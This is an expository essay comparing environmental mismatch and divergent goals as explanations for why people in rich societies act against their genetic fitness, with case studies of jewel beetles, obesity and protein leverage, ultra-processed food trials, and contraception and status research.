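# Environmental mismatch and divergent goals as explanations of modern human fitness failures

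## Fitness, evolved drives and two explanations of failure

In evolutionary biology, fitness is the expected contribution of an organism's genes to later generations. Many people in rich societies appear to lower theirs by eating until they are ill, using contraception, or having fewer children than they could raise. Very few volunteer as sperm or egg donors, although donors can have genetic children without having to raise them. This behavior needs explaining because natural selection shaped human motivation.

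There are two main explanations for modern humans' fitness failures. The first is that evolved motivations such as hunger and sexual desire are directed at fitness, but a new environment prevents them from achieving it. Biologists call this environmental or evolutionary mismatch. The second is that people never had fitness as a goal. They want food, sex, company and status, and are fairly good at getting them, and the effect on their reproduction is a by-product. The choice between these explanations also matters in discussions of artificial intelligence, where some writers treat human evolution as a precedent. They argue that selection produced human motives somewhat as training produces an AI system's behaviour, so the human outcome might indicate what goals trained systems will have.

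### Counting gene copies

A child inherits half of each parent's genes. Any gene copy a woman carries therefore has a one-in-two chance of being passed to each child, and two children carry, on average, one such copy between them. Her full sister has the same one-in-two chance of having inherited that copy from their parents, so each of the sister's children has a one-in-four chance of carrying it.

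Suppose the woman and her sister could each raise two children. If the woman instead spends part of her time helping in her sister's household, she raises one child and her sister raises four. The expected copies through her own children fall from one to a half, but the two extra nieces add a quarter each, so she breaks even. With three extra nieces, the total would be one and a quarter, and helping would produce more copies than staying at home.

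This wider count, called inclusive fitness, is an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of its relatives. It includes only the nieces who exist because of her help, not the two her sister would have had anyway. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the theory in 1964. It is usually summarized as the rule that natural selection favors helping when rb > c, where r is the relatedness of helper and helped (a half for full sisters), b is the number of extra children the helped relative raises, and c is the number the helper gives up. In the example, c is 1, so b has to exceed 2.

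The word "expected" in the definition excludes luck. Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, recall an old thought experiment about two identical organisms, one of which is killed by a falling tree. They differ in realised fitness, the number of offspring they actually leave, but have the same expected fitness because nothing about the dead one made it more likely to be standing there. The anthropologist Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, likewise treats fitness as a property of a design, averaged over the animals that have it, rather than a count of one animal's young. One man's childlessness is therefore no puzzle for evolutionary theory, but a habit that lowers average reproduction across millions of people may be.

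### Why selection builds drives for something else

An organism inherits its genes at conception from ancestors who reproduced under earlier conditions, and selection cannot anticipate the conditions the organism will meet. In *The Past Explains the Present*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) conclude that present selection pressures have no role in explaining how present organisms are built. The explanation lies in selection on the previous generation and those before it.

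No animal can perceive fitness, so natural selection cannot easily produce animals that seek fitness itself. An animal choosing a fruit or a partner cannot sense how many great-grandchildren will follow, but it can perceive sweetness, warmth or the look of a face. Where one of these accompanied reproductive success for long enough, selection could favour animals that sought it. Sweetness, for example, went along with calories, and calories with surviving to breed. A proxy is something that a drive seeks and that accompanied fitness in the ancestral environment. The drive is the evolved motivation to seek the proxy, and it moves behaviour without any thought of fitness.

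Symons supposes, for example, that men evolved a preference for women near the start of their fertile years. Because age is not directly visible, selection could only have tied this preference to physical features that reliably accompanied age in past populations. He points out that women in societies with contraception keep those features longer than their ancestors did. Aversions can work the same way. Symons reports the biologist Margie Profet's hypothesis that nausea in early pregnancy protects the embryo from toxins in food. The nausea responds to bitter and pungent smells and tastes, which are cues of toxicity, so a harmless food that tastes bitter will also set it off.

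The primatologist Robin Dunbar had suggested something like a general fitness-seeking rule behind all these specific drives, such as "maximise the number of offspring you rear", which would produce different behaviour in different circumstances. Symons answers that a mind consisting of this rule would be like a chess program consisting only of the instruction "win". The instruction defines success but contains nothing about how to move a bishop. A chess program also needs a way to recognise positions and prefer some to others, and in an animal the specific drives do this.

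Tooby and Cosmides call an organism an adaptation executor: it runs the mechanisms it inherited, and does not work out what would maximise its fitness. They trace the contrary view, that organisms pursue fitness itself, to a confusion between evolution and the mechanisms inside animals. Evolution is a feedback process that resembles the pursuit of a goal, and some of those mechanisms do pursue goals, but it does not follow that evolution's "goal" is the animal's goal. When an organism's behaviour promotes its fitness, apart from coincidence, it does so because present conditions resemble past ones in the respects that its mechanisms depend on.

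Describing organisms as pursuing fitness and describing them as executing adaptations predict different behaviour when conditions change. One can object that the distinction only separates "how" from "why", and that executing adaptations is perhaps how organisms pursue fitness, just as a chess computer executes instructions and is still said to play to win. For an animal in its ancestral environment, the choice of description matters little, because both predict much the same behaviour. But in a changed environment, an agent that tracked fitness would lose interest in sweetness on learning that eating sweet food no longer improved its fitness, whereas an adaptation executor may learn this and still like sweet food.

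### Adaptation and adaptiveness

Much confusion about the modern cases comes from the similarity between the words "adaptation" and "adaptive". Symons calls a trait an adaptation if, in the past, individuals with the trait outreproduced those without it because of what the trait did, over enough generations to establish it. Behaviour is adaptive if it promotes fitness now. His example is the human taste for sugar, which is an adaptation "whether or not it is currently adaptive". Evidence that people who love sugar have fewer children today would therefore not refute the claim about the taste's origin.

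A habit can also raise fitness today without being an adaptation, if it is too new for selection to have produced it. And an adaptation that works perfectly can be associated with low reproduction. Symons gives the example of fever. If fever fights infection, the animals with the highest fevers may well have the fewest young, because they are the sickest.

Symons was arguing against a research programme that counted people's offspring to show that human behaviour is surprisingly adaptive. He objected mainly that researchers can learn nothing about how the mind works from such counts, but he added that the premise looked wrong. People in industrial societies reproduce far below their potential, and most of them choose to have many fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because some couples of ordinary means have very large families, though few people want to copy them.

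### Mismatch stated exactly

Bourrat and Griffiths give mismatch a general form. It takes a biological unit with some trait, P, an actual environment, a reference environment, and a measure of how well the unit does. In evolutionary medicine the measure is expected fitness, W. Writing E₁ for the reference environment and E₂ for the actual one, the trait is mismatched when

W(P, E₂) < W(P, E₁).

So the same trait yields less fitness where the organism lives than it would in the environment of comparison. For evolutionary mismatch, E₁ is the environment to which selection adapted the trait. Critics have mocked this idea because human ancestors lived in many places over a very long time. Bourrat and Griffiths reply that researchers normally mean a set of parameters in a model of selection, not a place or a date. The parameters' values average over the conditions the population went through,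 weighted by how much each condition counted. Some parameters are hard to recover, but others are easy, such as the load of parasitic worms in the gut, which was roughly constant through human evolution and has almost vanished in rich countries.

The inequality alone would count too many cases as mismatch, so they also require that the environment changed by more than the organism could adjust to through evolution, development or physiology. This excludes ordinary error. A water flea grows armour when it detects chemical traces of predators, and occasionally one grows armour and ends up in a pond without predators. It has wasted resources, but the rule it followed may still have been the best one available, since even the best rule errs at a predictable rate when cues are imperfect. Evolutionary mismatch begins when a change in the environment breaks the link between the cue and what used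 to follow from it, which makes the rule a bad one.

Other philosophers define mismatch differently. Morris compares the actual environment with the best possible one. Bourrat and Griffiths object that this definition makes rainforests mismatched to the poor soils on which they evolved, and that it makes mismatch another word for doing badly, so it cannot explain why anything does badly. Cofnas counts any novelty that stops a trait from doing its evolved job, even a beneficial one, such as a house without cats for a mouse equipped to flee them. In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) still require harm, but the trait need not have been an adaptation. Island birds may have lost their fear of predators because fear was useless there or merely because nothing maintained it, and in either case they are harmed when rats arrive. The harm also need not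 be to fitness, so they would count a disease of old age that does not reduce the number of descendants its victims leave. Harm to fitness is the relevant measure for explaining why people fail to reproduce, and it may exclude an illness that strikes after the childbearing years.

The human comparison must show that the trait in question contributes less to fitness in the new environment, whatever has happened to fitness overall. John Tooby remarked to Symons that people since the invention of farming cannot have behaved too maladaptively, since there are so many more of them than before. Modern medicine alone could give a woman who bears three children more surviving offspring than an ancestor who bore six and lost four. A comparison of whole lives might therefore show higher fitness today even if a particular drive was doing damage.

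### The beetle and the bottle

A well-known animal case illustrates the schema. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) described male jewel beetles of the genus *Julodimorpha* in Western Australia trying to copulate with discarded beer bottles. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the males were flying one or two metres above the ground in search of the large, flightless females when two of them landed on a bottle. Gwynne and Rentz saw six males mount bottles, and the males stayed on until something removed them, in some cases ants that attacked them.

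The cue seems to have been a combination of colour and texture. The bottles were a glossy brown like the females, and a band of small bumps near the base reflected light much as the dimples on a female's wing covers do. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted no males, which is some evidence that colour mattered, but a wine bottle also differs from a stubby in other ways. Gwynne and Rentz suggested these cues without testing them in a controlled experiment.

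The response once helped males reproduce. Gwynne explained in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011) that larger females carry more eggs, so selection favoured males that went for the largest brown female they could find. An occasional mistake did a male little harm, because sperm takes little energy to produce. Before there were bottles, nearly everything on the ground that was large, brown, glossy and dimpled was a female beetle. If q is the share of such objects that are females, and b is the number of offspring a male can expect from mounting a female, the response produces about q × b offspring per attempt, which makes it a good response when q is close to 1.

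Then people threw bottles out along the roads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bottles came to make up four in ten of these objects. The value of the response would fall from about b to 0.6b, before allowing for ants or the hours a male spends on the glass. The males' preference for size would lower it further if it has no upper limit, because they would then choose a bottle over any female nearby. This decline requires no change in the males themselves. The review *The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis* distinguishes inputs that now differ in quantity or intensity from inputs that have lost their old association with fitness, and the bottle is an example of both.

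Still, the inequality is inferred in the beetle's case. Gwynne said that the females were "probably" losing mates, and Scientific American noted that nobody had studied whether the bottles harm the population. Lloyd and colleagues turn to a case with firmer evidence, that of aquatic insects that lay their eggs on solar panels. The insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. Horváth and his co-workers found that the panels polarised reflected light more strongly than water does, and that the insects preferred the panels in choice experiments. Eggs laid on a panel die, so the loss of fitness is clear. When the researchers added white, non-polarising borders to the panels, the panels' attractiveness fell by a factor of between 10 and 26.

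### A goal that was never fitness

The rival explanation is that the agent has a divergent goal, meaning a goal that it pursues competently but that differs from the quantity it was selected for. When the fitness of someone with a divergent goal falls, she has made no mistake by her own standards, because she was not pursuing fitness.

Environmental mismatch and divergent goals can produce the same low fitness. In an invented village, people take great pleasure in tending infants but feel no separate urge to conceive. That pleasure was enough to sustain reproduction among their ancestors, because the only infants available were their own or their relatives'. Then a factory begins to sell a doll with the weight, warmth and smell of a newborn. Ines and Marta each buy one at twenty. They tend it every evening, feel that nothing is missing, and have no children by forty. A biologist who recorded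 only their offspring would classify both women as identical cases of mismatch.

Suppose a doctor had told Ines and Marta at twenty-five how the dolls affect the wish for a child, and had offered to take theirs away. Ines is appalled and hands hers over at once, because she had always pictured grown children at her table and the doll had misled her with a false cue. Marta was not deceived, and says she had already worked out the effect. She likes tending something small, the doll satisfies that desire better than a baby would, and she sees no reason to go through a pregnancy.

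If the dolls were banned, both women might have children, so a ban would not tell them apart. They differ in how they respond to the truth while the doll is still available. Ines's answer does not show that she wants fitness. She wants children she can know, and counting the copies of her genes in her nieces would not console her for being childless. Marta still fits the schema of mismatch, because her drive increased her fitness before the dolls came and no longer does. The two explanations may therefore be less opposed than they look, and whether they exclude each other has to be judged from the real cases.

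### Three questions for sorting the cases

None of these writers offers a test that separates an Ines from a Marta. The following three questions are a device made for the purpose here, to put to every human case in turn:

1. Did the drive's results raise fitness in the ancestral environment?
2. Does the person still get what the drive seeks?
3. Does a person who knows the result and has a remedy take it, and for the sake of what?

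If a drive never raised fitness, there is no failure for a change of environment to explain, and the habit may be a by-product of something else. If it did raise fitness, the explanation depends on whether people still get what the drive makes them want. A couple who want a child and cannot conceive are not getting it. A person with plenty of sweet food can satisfy the taste for sweetness, so any loss of fitness arises because sweet food is no longer reliably healthy.

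It can be hard to tell what a drive seeks. The male beetle may be seeking a female and mistaking the bottle for one, or he may be seeking a large brown dimpled surface, which the bottle provides. His refusal to leave somewhat favours the second interpretation. But no one can explain the situation to a beetle and see what he does next, so the question about knowledge and remedies cannot be answered for him. It can be answered for people, so the human cases contain evidence that the beetle's case lacks.

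People also fail to take remedies that they want, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Symons cites fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked newly introduced tobacco and cannabis. The damage to their health was obvious, but some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. An Efe smoker who valued smoking above his health would resemble Marta, while one who wanted to stop and could not would be closer to Ines, except that knowing the truth had not enabled him to stop. Both would make the same trip, so the evidence has to include what people say they want and what they try and fail to do, as well as what they end up doing.

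## Obesity: an appetite in a food supply it did not evolve for

Obesity is a standard example of evolutionary mismatch in humans. *Stranger in a strange land* (2018), by the philosopher Rick Morris, lists it with depression, insomnia and short sight among the conditions that researchers in evolutionary medicine explain this way. Clinicians usually call an adult obese at a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. McGrosky, Luke and colleagues attribute more than four million deaths a year to obesity in *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (2025). They also report that it was rare in the United States in the 1800s and is still rare in traditional farming and foraging communities.

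According to the mismatch explanation, human appetite kept most people lean on the foods of the past but does not do so on the foods that shops now sell. For this to be evolutionary mismatch, the new food must make people overeat, and the overeating must lower their fitness. The evidence for the first condition is much better than the evidence for the second.

### How the body regulates eating

People gain fat only if they take in more energy than they use, but they cannot sense calories directly. Hunger depends on several signals. The hormones leptin and insulin reduce appetite, and ghrelin increases it. After a meal, the gut releases other hormones, including glucagon-like peptide 1 (GLP-1), which acts on feeding centres in the brain.

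There are also separate appetites for particular nutrients. *Protein appetite as an integrator in the obesity system* (Raubenheimer and Simpson, 2023) reviews evidence for them in slime moulds, insects, fish and mammals. When protein runs short, the liver releases the hormone FGF21, and mice given extra FGF21 choose more protein and lose some of their preference for sweet food. In one experiment, volunteers spent two weeks on a diet with only 5% of its energy from protein. When they could then choose freely from many foods, they picked savoury, high-protein ones and ate more protein without eating more calories in total.

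These appetites conflict when no combination of the available foods has the right proportions. An animal must then eat too much of one nutrient or too little of another, and Bourrat and Griffiths call the way it balances the two a "rule of compromise". Spider monkeys, orangutans and chimpanzees, among other primates, keep their protein intake within narrow limits and let fat and carbohydrate vary. Humans seem to follow a similar rule. Bourrat and Griffiths suggest that it worked well in the ancestral environment, because the body has trouble storing protein and because foods high in fat and carbohydrate but low in protein were rare, whereas they are now widely available.

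### Protein leverage

Suppose that a man eats every day until he has had 300 kcal of protein. If protein makes up a share p of the energy in his food, his total intake is

E = 300 / p.

A man who eats until he has had 300 kcal of protein eats 2,000 kcal in total when protein makes up 15% of his diet. If cheap fat, starch and sugar dilute that share to 12.5%, he eats 2,400 kcal. The extra 400 kcal are all fat and carbohydrate, which rise from 1,700 to 2,100 kcal. Raubenheimer and Simpson call this effect protein leverage, because a small change in the protein share produces a large change in how much else a person eats. They argue that it has contributed to the rise in obesity.

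Real people do not hold their protein intake perfectly constant. Researchers measure how nearly they do so with an exponent L:

E = 2,000 × (p / 0.15)^L.

If L is −1, leverage is complete and the formula gives the same figures as before. If L is 0, the protein share makes no difference to total intake. Raubenheimer and Simpson put the value from human trials at around −0.3, which gives much smaller increases:

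| Protein share of energy | Daily intake if leverage is complete (L = −1) | Daily intake at the measured strength (L = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,000 kcal | 2,000 kcal |
| 12.5% | 2,400 kcal | about 2,110 kcal |
| 10% | 3,000 kcal | about 2,260 kcal |

So the fall from 15% to 12.5% would add about 110 kcal a day, and the man would get somewhat less energy from protein than before, about 264 kcal. The extra 110 kcal can still make a person fatter, although a heavier body uses more energy, so the gain would eventually level off.

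Gosby, Conigrave and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Protein Leverage in Lean Humans*, tested the idea on 22 lean adults who lived in a sleep centre in Sydney for three periods of four days. They made 28 foods in three versions, with 10%, 15% or 25% protein, matched for taste and energy density so that participants could not easily tell them apart. People ate 12% more energy on the 10% menu than on the 15% menu, which is close to the increase in the table. About 70% of the extra energy came from snacks between meals, and people chose savoury snacks over sweet ones. The hypothesis also predicted that people would eat less on the 25% menu than on the 15% menu, but they did not.

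A Jamaican trial, *Developmental contributions to macronutrient selection*, did find the full pattern, with energy intake rising progressively as the protein share fell from 25% to 10%. Its 63 participants were not an ideal sample, because they were adults who had survived severe malnutrition and may not have been in a stable metabolic state when the trial began. A third trial, in Maastricht, compared diets of 5%, 15% and 30% protein in 79 people. They ate least at 30%, but no more at 5% than at 15%. Raubenheimer and Simpson infer that protein leverage stops working somewhere below 10%, where a person would have to eat impossible amounts to get enough protein.

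The effect of low-protein food on weight depends on what dilutes the protein. Raubenheimer and Simpson illustrate this with a trial that compared a low-fat, plant-based diet with a high-fat ketogenic one. The two diets had a similar share of energy from protein, but the plant-based food contained much more water and fibre and so had only about half as much protein per gram. People ate nearly one and a half times as much of it by weight but took in fewer calories, because each gram contained about half as many. An appetite that makes an animal eat more when its food is low in protein does little harm if the rest of the food is leaves, but more if it is oil and sugar.

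Surveys of what people normally eat also show that energy intake is higher where the protein share is lower, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments, in which researchers set the protein share themselves. If protein intake varies little for any reason, anyone who eats extra fat and carbohydrate will have a lower protein share, even if they ate the extra because it was cheap or because they were bored. Higher energy intake also does not always go with greater fatness. *Evidence for protein leverage in a general population sample* followed Finnish children from about age 7 to 16 and found exponents between −0.25 and −0.36, but the children who consumed more energy did not have a higher age-adjusted body mass index at any age.

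### Trials of ultra-processed food

Many of the low-protein foods in modern diets are ultra-processed, which means they are industrial products made mostly of cheap refined ingredients and additives, with little whole food. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomized trial of whether such food makes people eat more. Ten men and ten women, with an average age of 31 and an average body mass index of 27, lived for 28 days in a research ward of the US National Institutes of Health. They ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The meals offered on the two diets had nearly the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and sodium.

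Participants ate about 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. The extra energy came from carbohydrate (280 kcal) and fat (230 kcal), while protein intake was nearly the same. Participants gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg in two weeks on the unprocessed one. Some of this was probably water, since they ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet, but their measured body fat also rose by 0.4 kg on that diet and fell by 0.3 kg on the unprocessed one.

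Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so better taste does not seem to explain why they ate more on the ultra-processed diet. They also reported similar hunger and fullness once the researchers had adjusted for how much energy they ate. They did eat about 17 kcal a minute faster on the ultra-processed diet, perhaps because the food was softer and easier to swallow, so they had eaten more by the time they felt full. Although the diets were matched for overall energy density, the ultra-processed food had about 85% more calories per gram than the other diet's food when drinks were excluded. The researchers had dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals, which lowered that diet's average. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* considers energy density and eating rate, rather than processing itself, as the causes of the extra intake.

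Protein leverage may also have contributed. The ultra-processed diet offered 14% of its energy as protein and the other diet 15.6%. Hall and colleagues calculated that complete leverage could explain at most about half of the difference in intake, while leverage with an exponent of −0.3 would explain only about 80 kcal, or a sixth. Raubenheimer and Simpson answer that leverage may have been stronger, because the diets participants chose from the food on offer differed more in protein, at 16.4% and 19.9%. As with the surveys, however, this difference does not show that leverage caused the extra eating, because people who eat the same amount of protein and 500 kcal more of other things will have a lower protein share whatever made them eat more. Hall and colleagues also ask why participants who were short of protein did not pick the high-protein items. The reason may be that many ultra-processed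 foods combine their ingredients in a way that makes it hard to eat the protein without the rest.

In the same trial, however, participants ate the same amount on both diets during the one day a week they spent in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use. The menus for those days were not used on other days. The effect may therefore depend on the particular meals or on the setting.

A longer trial, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, gave 55 overweight or obese adults in England eight weeks each of minimally processed and ultra-processed food, this time with both diets following the official British guidelines for healthy eating. Participants lost weight on both diets, but more on minimally processed food (2.06% of body weight) than on ultra-processed food (1.05%). *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review, notes that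 all such trials have been small and short, with roughly 10 to 55 participants and durations of two days to eight weeks. They show that the kind of food on offer can change how much people eat within days, but they cannot show how much it has contributed to the rise in obesity over several decades.

### Whether people have become less active

People could also have become fatter because they move less. This would still be a mismatch, but it would arise because appetite failed to adjust to office work and cars, and the food itself might not be a cause.

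McGrosky and colleagues compared 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including Hadza hunter-gatherers, Tsimane farmers in Bolivia, Siberian herders and city dwellers in rich countries. They measured energy use with the doubly labelled water method, in which people drink water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The rates at which the two leave the body over one or two weeks show how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and therefore how much energy they use in daily life.

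People in richer countries used more energy in total because they have larger bodies. After adjustment for body size, they used about 6% less than people in the least developed economies, but they spent no less on physical activity. The difference was mainly in basal expenditure, the energy a body uses at rest. One hypothesis is that people with fewer infections and parasites spend less energy on their immune systems. The Hadza, who walk and dig for their food, used about as much energy for their size as Americans and Norwegians. Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2012), in *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity*, had already measured the Hadza's energy use to test the common belief that foragers burn more calories than Westerners.

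Lower energy expenditure could account for at most about a tenth of the rise in body fat that accompanies economic development. McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the rest to eating. In the 25 populations with dietary data, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet. However, the researchers did not measure food intake directly in most of these populations and inferred its role largely by elimination. They also compared different societies at one time, rather than the same society before and after it grew rich. *Doubly labelled water assessment of energy expenditure* reports that the energy people spend on activity did not fall during the decades in which obesity increased.

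### Thrifty genes

An older evolutionary explanation concerns how the body stores energy. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that some people carry a "thrifty genotype", which helped their ancestors build up reserves when food was plentiful and survive when it was scarce. He argued that the same genes lead to type 2 diabetes where food is always plentiful. This is a mismatch hypothesis, although it appeared more than twenty years before anyone used the word "mismatch" in this sense.

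In 1992 Hales and Barker proposed the "thrifty phenotype" as a rival to Neel's hypothesis. Bourrat and Griffiths describe it as a developmental hypothesis, in which a fetus whose mother is badly nourished develops a body suited to scarcity, and that body is prone to diabetes and obesity if the child grows up with plenty of food. The risk should then follow the mother's nutrition rather than ancestry, as Neel's hypothesis implies, so a child conceived during a famine would be at greater risk than a sibling conceived after it. Both effects could be real, and Bourrat and Griffiths say that many empirical questions about the developmental hypothesis are still open.

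A common objection to the thrifty genotype hypothesis is that it predicts more obesity than we see. If famines had strongly favoured thrifty genes for thousands of generations, nearly everyone should have them by now, and nearly everyone with enough money for food should be obese, yet many people in rich countries stay thin. A defender can reply that famines differed from place to place, and that the genes might cause obesity only in combination with certain diets. The rarity of obesity among living foragers and traditional farmers is also a problem for the hypothesis, since a body adapted to store fat in good times should do so between hungry seasons. However, a useful reserve may be much smaller than the amount of fat that defines obesity.

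Obesity may not be new. *Reverse-engineering the Venus figurines* proposes an explanation for obesity in the Palaeolithic, the period from which small carvings of very heavy women survive. A few obese people in the Ice Age would show that obesity was possible before industrialization, but they would not refute the mismatch explanation, which has to account for how common obesity has become.

An appetite that is the same in everyone can lead to overeating if the food changes enough, so none of the work on protein leverage or ultra-processed food depends on thrifty genes.

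### Whether obesity lowers fitness

Doctors worry about obesity because it makes people ill, but illness is not the same as low fitness. *Be fruitful and multiply* (Morris, 2019) makes this point against evolutionary medicine in general. Short sight is bad for a person's eyes, but with glasses it may not affect how many children she has. Breast cancer can be devastating yet have little effect on a woman's fitness if it comes long after her last child. Morris also imagines a childless woman of thirty who has had her tubes tied and is an only child of only children. Her expected contribution to later generations is close to zero whatever she does, but her health can still improve or collapse over the next fifty years.

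Much of the harm from obesity comes late in life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has two children by the age of 35 and that diabetes later kills her at 70 instead of 80. She still has her two children, but if she would have spent those ten years helping her daughter, and her help would have led to 0.2 more grandchildren on average, she loses 0.2 × ¼, or 0.05 gene copies. Having one child fewer would have reduced her total by half a copy, ten times as much. Obesity that began in adolescence and made it harder to find a partner or conceive could lower fitness far more. This may well happen to some people, but the number of deaths from obesity doesn't measure how often.

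The feeding trials and energy surveys measured only food, energy and weight, so they cannot show whether heavier people leave fewer descendants. Answering that requires counts of children and grandchildren. Long-running health studies are a natural place to look, and Morris mentions the Framingham study, which became famous for identifying risk factors for heart disease. But those factors do not necessarily reduce the number of children people have, and a simple count by body weight could mislead in either direction. Pregnancy can leave a woman heavier, so mothers of large families might weigh more because they had the children. Poverty and education may also affect both weight and family size.

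Even without these distortions, the count would compare heavy and thin people in the same modern environment, whereas mismatch requires that the human appetite contributes less to fitness now than it did in the ancestral environment. Thin people with access to modern food have much the same appetite as everyone else, and may be thin because of money, a strict upbringing or luck. Hardly anyone in a rich country is now in danger of starving, so this shared appetite could contribute less to fitness than it once did even if heavier people have as many children as thin ones.

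Obesity is a well-supported example of an old appetite causing bad health in a new food supply, but whether it reduces fitness is an open question. Morris's solution is to treat mismatch as a heuristic for medical research. A doctor looking for the cause of her patients' illness can usefully ask what has changed since the Stone Age, without knowing whether the illness affects their reproduction.

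### What people get from eating and what they want instead

Appetite almost certainly raised fitness in the ancestral environment, because people who felt no hunger would have starved. Many primates give priority to protein, which suggests that this priority is also very old.

Most people in rich countries also get what their appetite seeks. In Hall's trial, participants found the ultra-processed meals pleasant, ended them satisfied, and ate the same amount of protein as on the other diet. If protein leverage is right, people overeat low-protein food because they keep eating until they have enough protein. A man who eats 2,400 kcal to reach 300 kcal of protein does get what he was seeking, unlike the male beetles that tried to mate with beer bottles. Savoury snacks that contain little protein, which Raubenheimer and Simpson call protein decoys, are a partial exception. Savoury taste is a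 cue to protein, so a person drawn to crisps by their taste remains hungry for protein, though she can usually make up the shortfall by eating more.

People who know what overeating does to them often want to stop. Many diet, and some volunteer for trials that control what they eat for months or years. Doctors now widely prescribe drugs that reduce appetite by imitating the hormone GLP-1. The demand for these drugs is good evidence that many people do not endorse their own hunger. It also suggests that knowledge does little to change hunger. Someone who learns that her breakfast is low in protein and high in sugar is no less hungry at eleven o'clock, as one would expect of an adaptation executor. The drugs work because they act on the signals that produce hunger, so patients do not have to overrule it at every meal.

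People usually want to lose weight to be healthier, look better and move about comfortably. Morris's sterilised woman has these reasons to take the drug, and so does a childless man of seventy with no living relatives. If people wanted to be thinner for the sake of their descendants, neither would have a reason to take it. Some women do lose weight because they hope to conceive, but, like Ines in the invented village, they want children rather than fitness as such.

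People who cannot control their eating are therefore failing, by their own standards, to stay healthy or slim. They would still want this even if it had no effect on how many descendants they had.

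## Contraception: sex without conception

People who use contraception mostly get what they intend, which is sex without a pregnancy, whereas people who overeat often want to stop and cannot. Even so, evolutionary psychologists often explain both habits in the same way. In *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, Kanazawa (2003) compares sexual desire to the taste for sweets and fats, and argues that both have outlasted the conditions that made them useful.

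According to this account, a man who had sex more often and with more women used to have more children on average. Selection could therefore favour the desire for sex even in men who never thought about children. Contraception then allowed people to have sex without conceiving, but left the desire as strong as before. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, calls this explanation "adaptive lag". On this view, human minds evolved to strive for sex and status rather than for a family of a certain size, and two hundred years is too short for selection to have changed them. Colleran adds that many evolutionary psychologists explain falling fertility this way but have done almost no theoretical work on the idea.

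### Pérusse's study of men in Quebec

If the account is right, whatever once helped men have more children should still help them have more sex. In many earlier societies, rich and powerful men had more wives and more children than poor men. In industrial countries they do not reliably have more children, which Daniel Vining called "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology" in 1986. *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (Pérusse, 1993) tested whether high-status men in Quebec still had more sex.

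Pérusse could not count the children that men would have had without contraception, so he estimated them from how many partners each man had and how often he had sex with each one. His number of potential conceptions, NPC, is

NPC = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − p)^Pᵢ].

The sum is over a man's partners in a given period. Pᵢ is the number of times he had sex with partner i, and p is the chance that a single act leads to conception. So (1 − p)^Pᵢ is the chance that no act with that partner leads to conception, and one minus that is the chance that at least one does. Each partner adds at most one conception because a woman who is already pregnant cannot conceive again.

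Kanazawa repeats some worked figures by the psychologist Jeffry Simpson, which imply that p is about 3%. A man who has sex fifty times with one woman can expect 0.78 conceptions. Having sex two hundred times with her raises this only to 0.998, but dividing those two hundred times equally among four women raises it to 3.13. The measure therefore depends much more on the number of partners than on how often a man has sex with each. By the same formula, a contraceptive that reduces the chance of conception per act by 99% lowers the expected conceptions from fifty acts with one partner from 0.78 to about 0.015.

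Pérusse's sample contained 433 men. After he controlled for age, their status had no correlation with their number of children (r = 0.00) and a weak one with their potential conceptions (r = 0.16). Among unmarried men in their thirties, status correlated much more strongly with potential conceptions (r = 0.63). Pérusse concluded that without contraception and monogamy, high-status men would have considerably more children than other men.

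A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation between men in potential conceptions, and even one of 0.63 accounts for only about 40%. Pérusse's abstract reports that status explains "as much as 62%", so that figure must come from a favourable subgroup or analysis rather than the whole sample. Some of his subgroups contained only 8 or 14 men, and a few unusual people can produce a large correlation in groups that small. He called his sample representative, but Kanazawa objects that he found the men through acquaintances of students at two universities and included only white French speakers. He also relied on simple correlations within groups of similar age and marital status, so a third factor, such as religion, could have affected both a man's status and his sex life.

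Kanazawa repeated the test with the General Social Survey, which interviews a representative sample of American adults. Among 3,181 men in surveys from 1988 to 1996, those with higher incomes reported more partners since age 18 and more frequent sex in the past year, after adjustment for age, race, religion and marriage. Unmarried men with higher incomes also had more recent partners, but unmarried women with higher incomes did not. The effects were small. Among unmarried men, an income one standard deviation higher went with only 0.09 standard deviations more partners over five years. Kanazawa did not calculate potential conceptions, which would have required the number of sex acts with each partner.

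Status may still be connected to how many children men have. In the surveys that Kanazawa used, men with higher incomes had very slightly fewer children, but the usual question did not separate biological children from stepchildren and adopted children. Among respondents whom the 1994 survey asked about this, men with higher incomes had somewhat more biological children than men with lower incomes, while men with more education had fewer. Whether high-status men in the United States still leave more descendants therefore depends partly on whether status means income or education.

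Pérusse and Kanazawa also assume that people would have the same sex lives without contraception, and many would not. A woman who risked pregnancy every time she had sex might refuse a man she did not expect to stay. A married couple might have sex less often once they had as many children as they could feed. NPC estimates how many conceptions men's present sex lives would produce if every contraceptive suddenly stopped working, not how many would occur in a society that had never had contraceptives.

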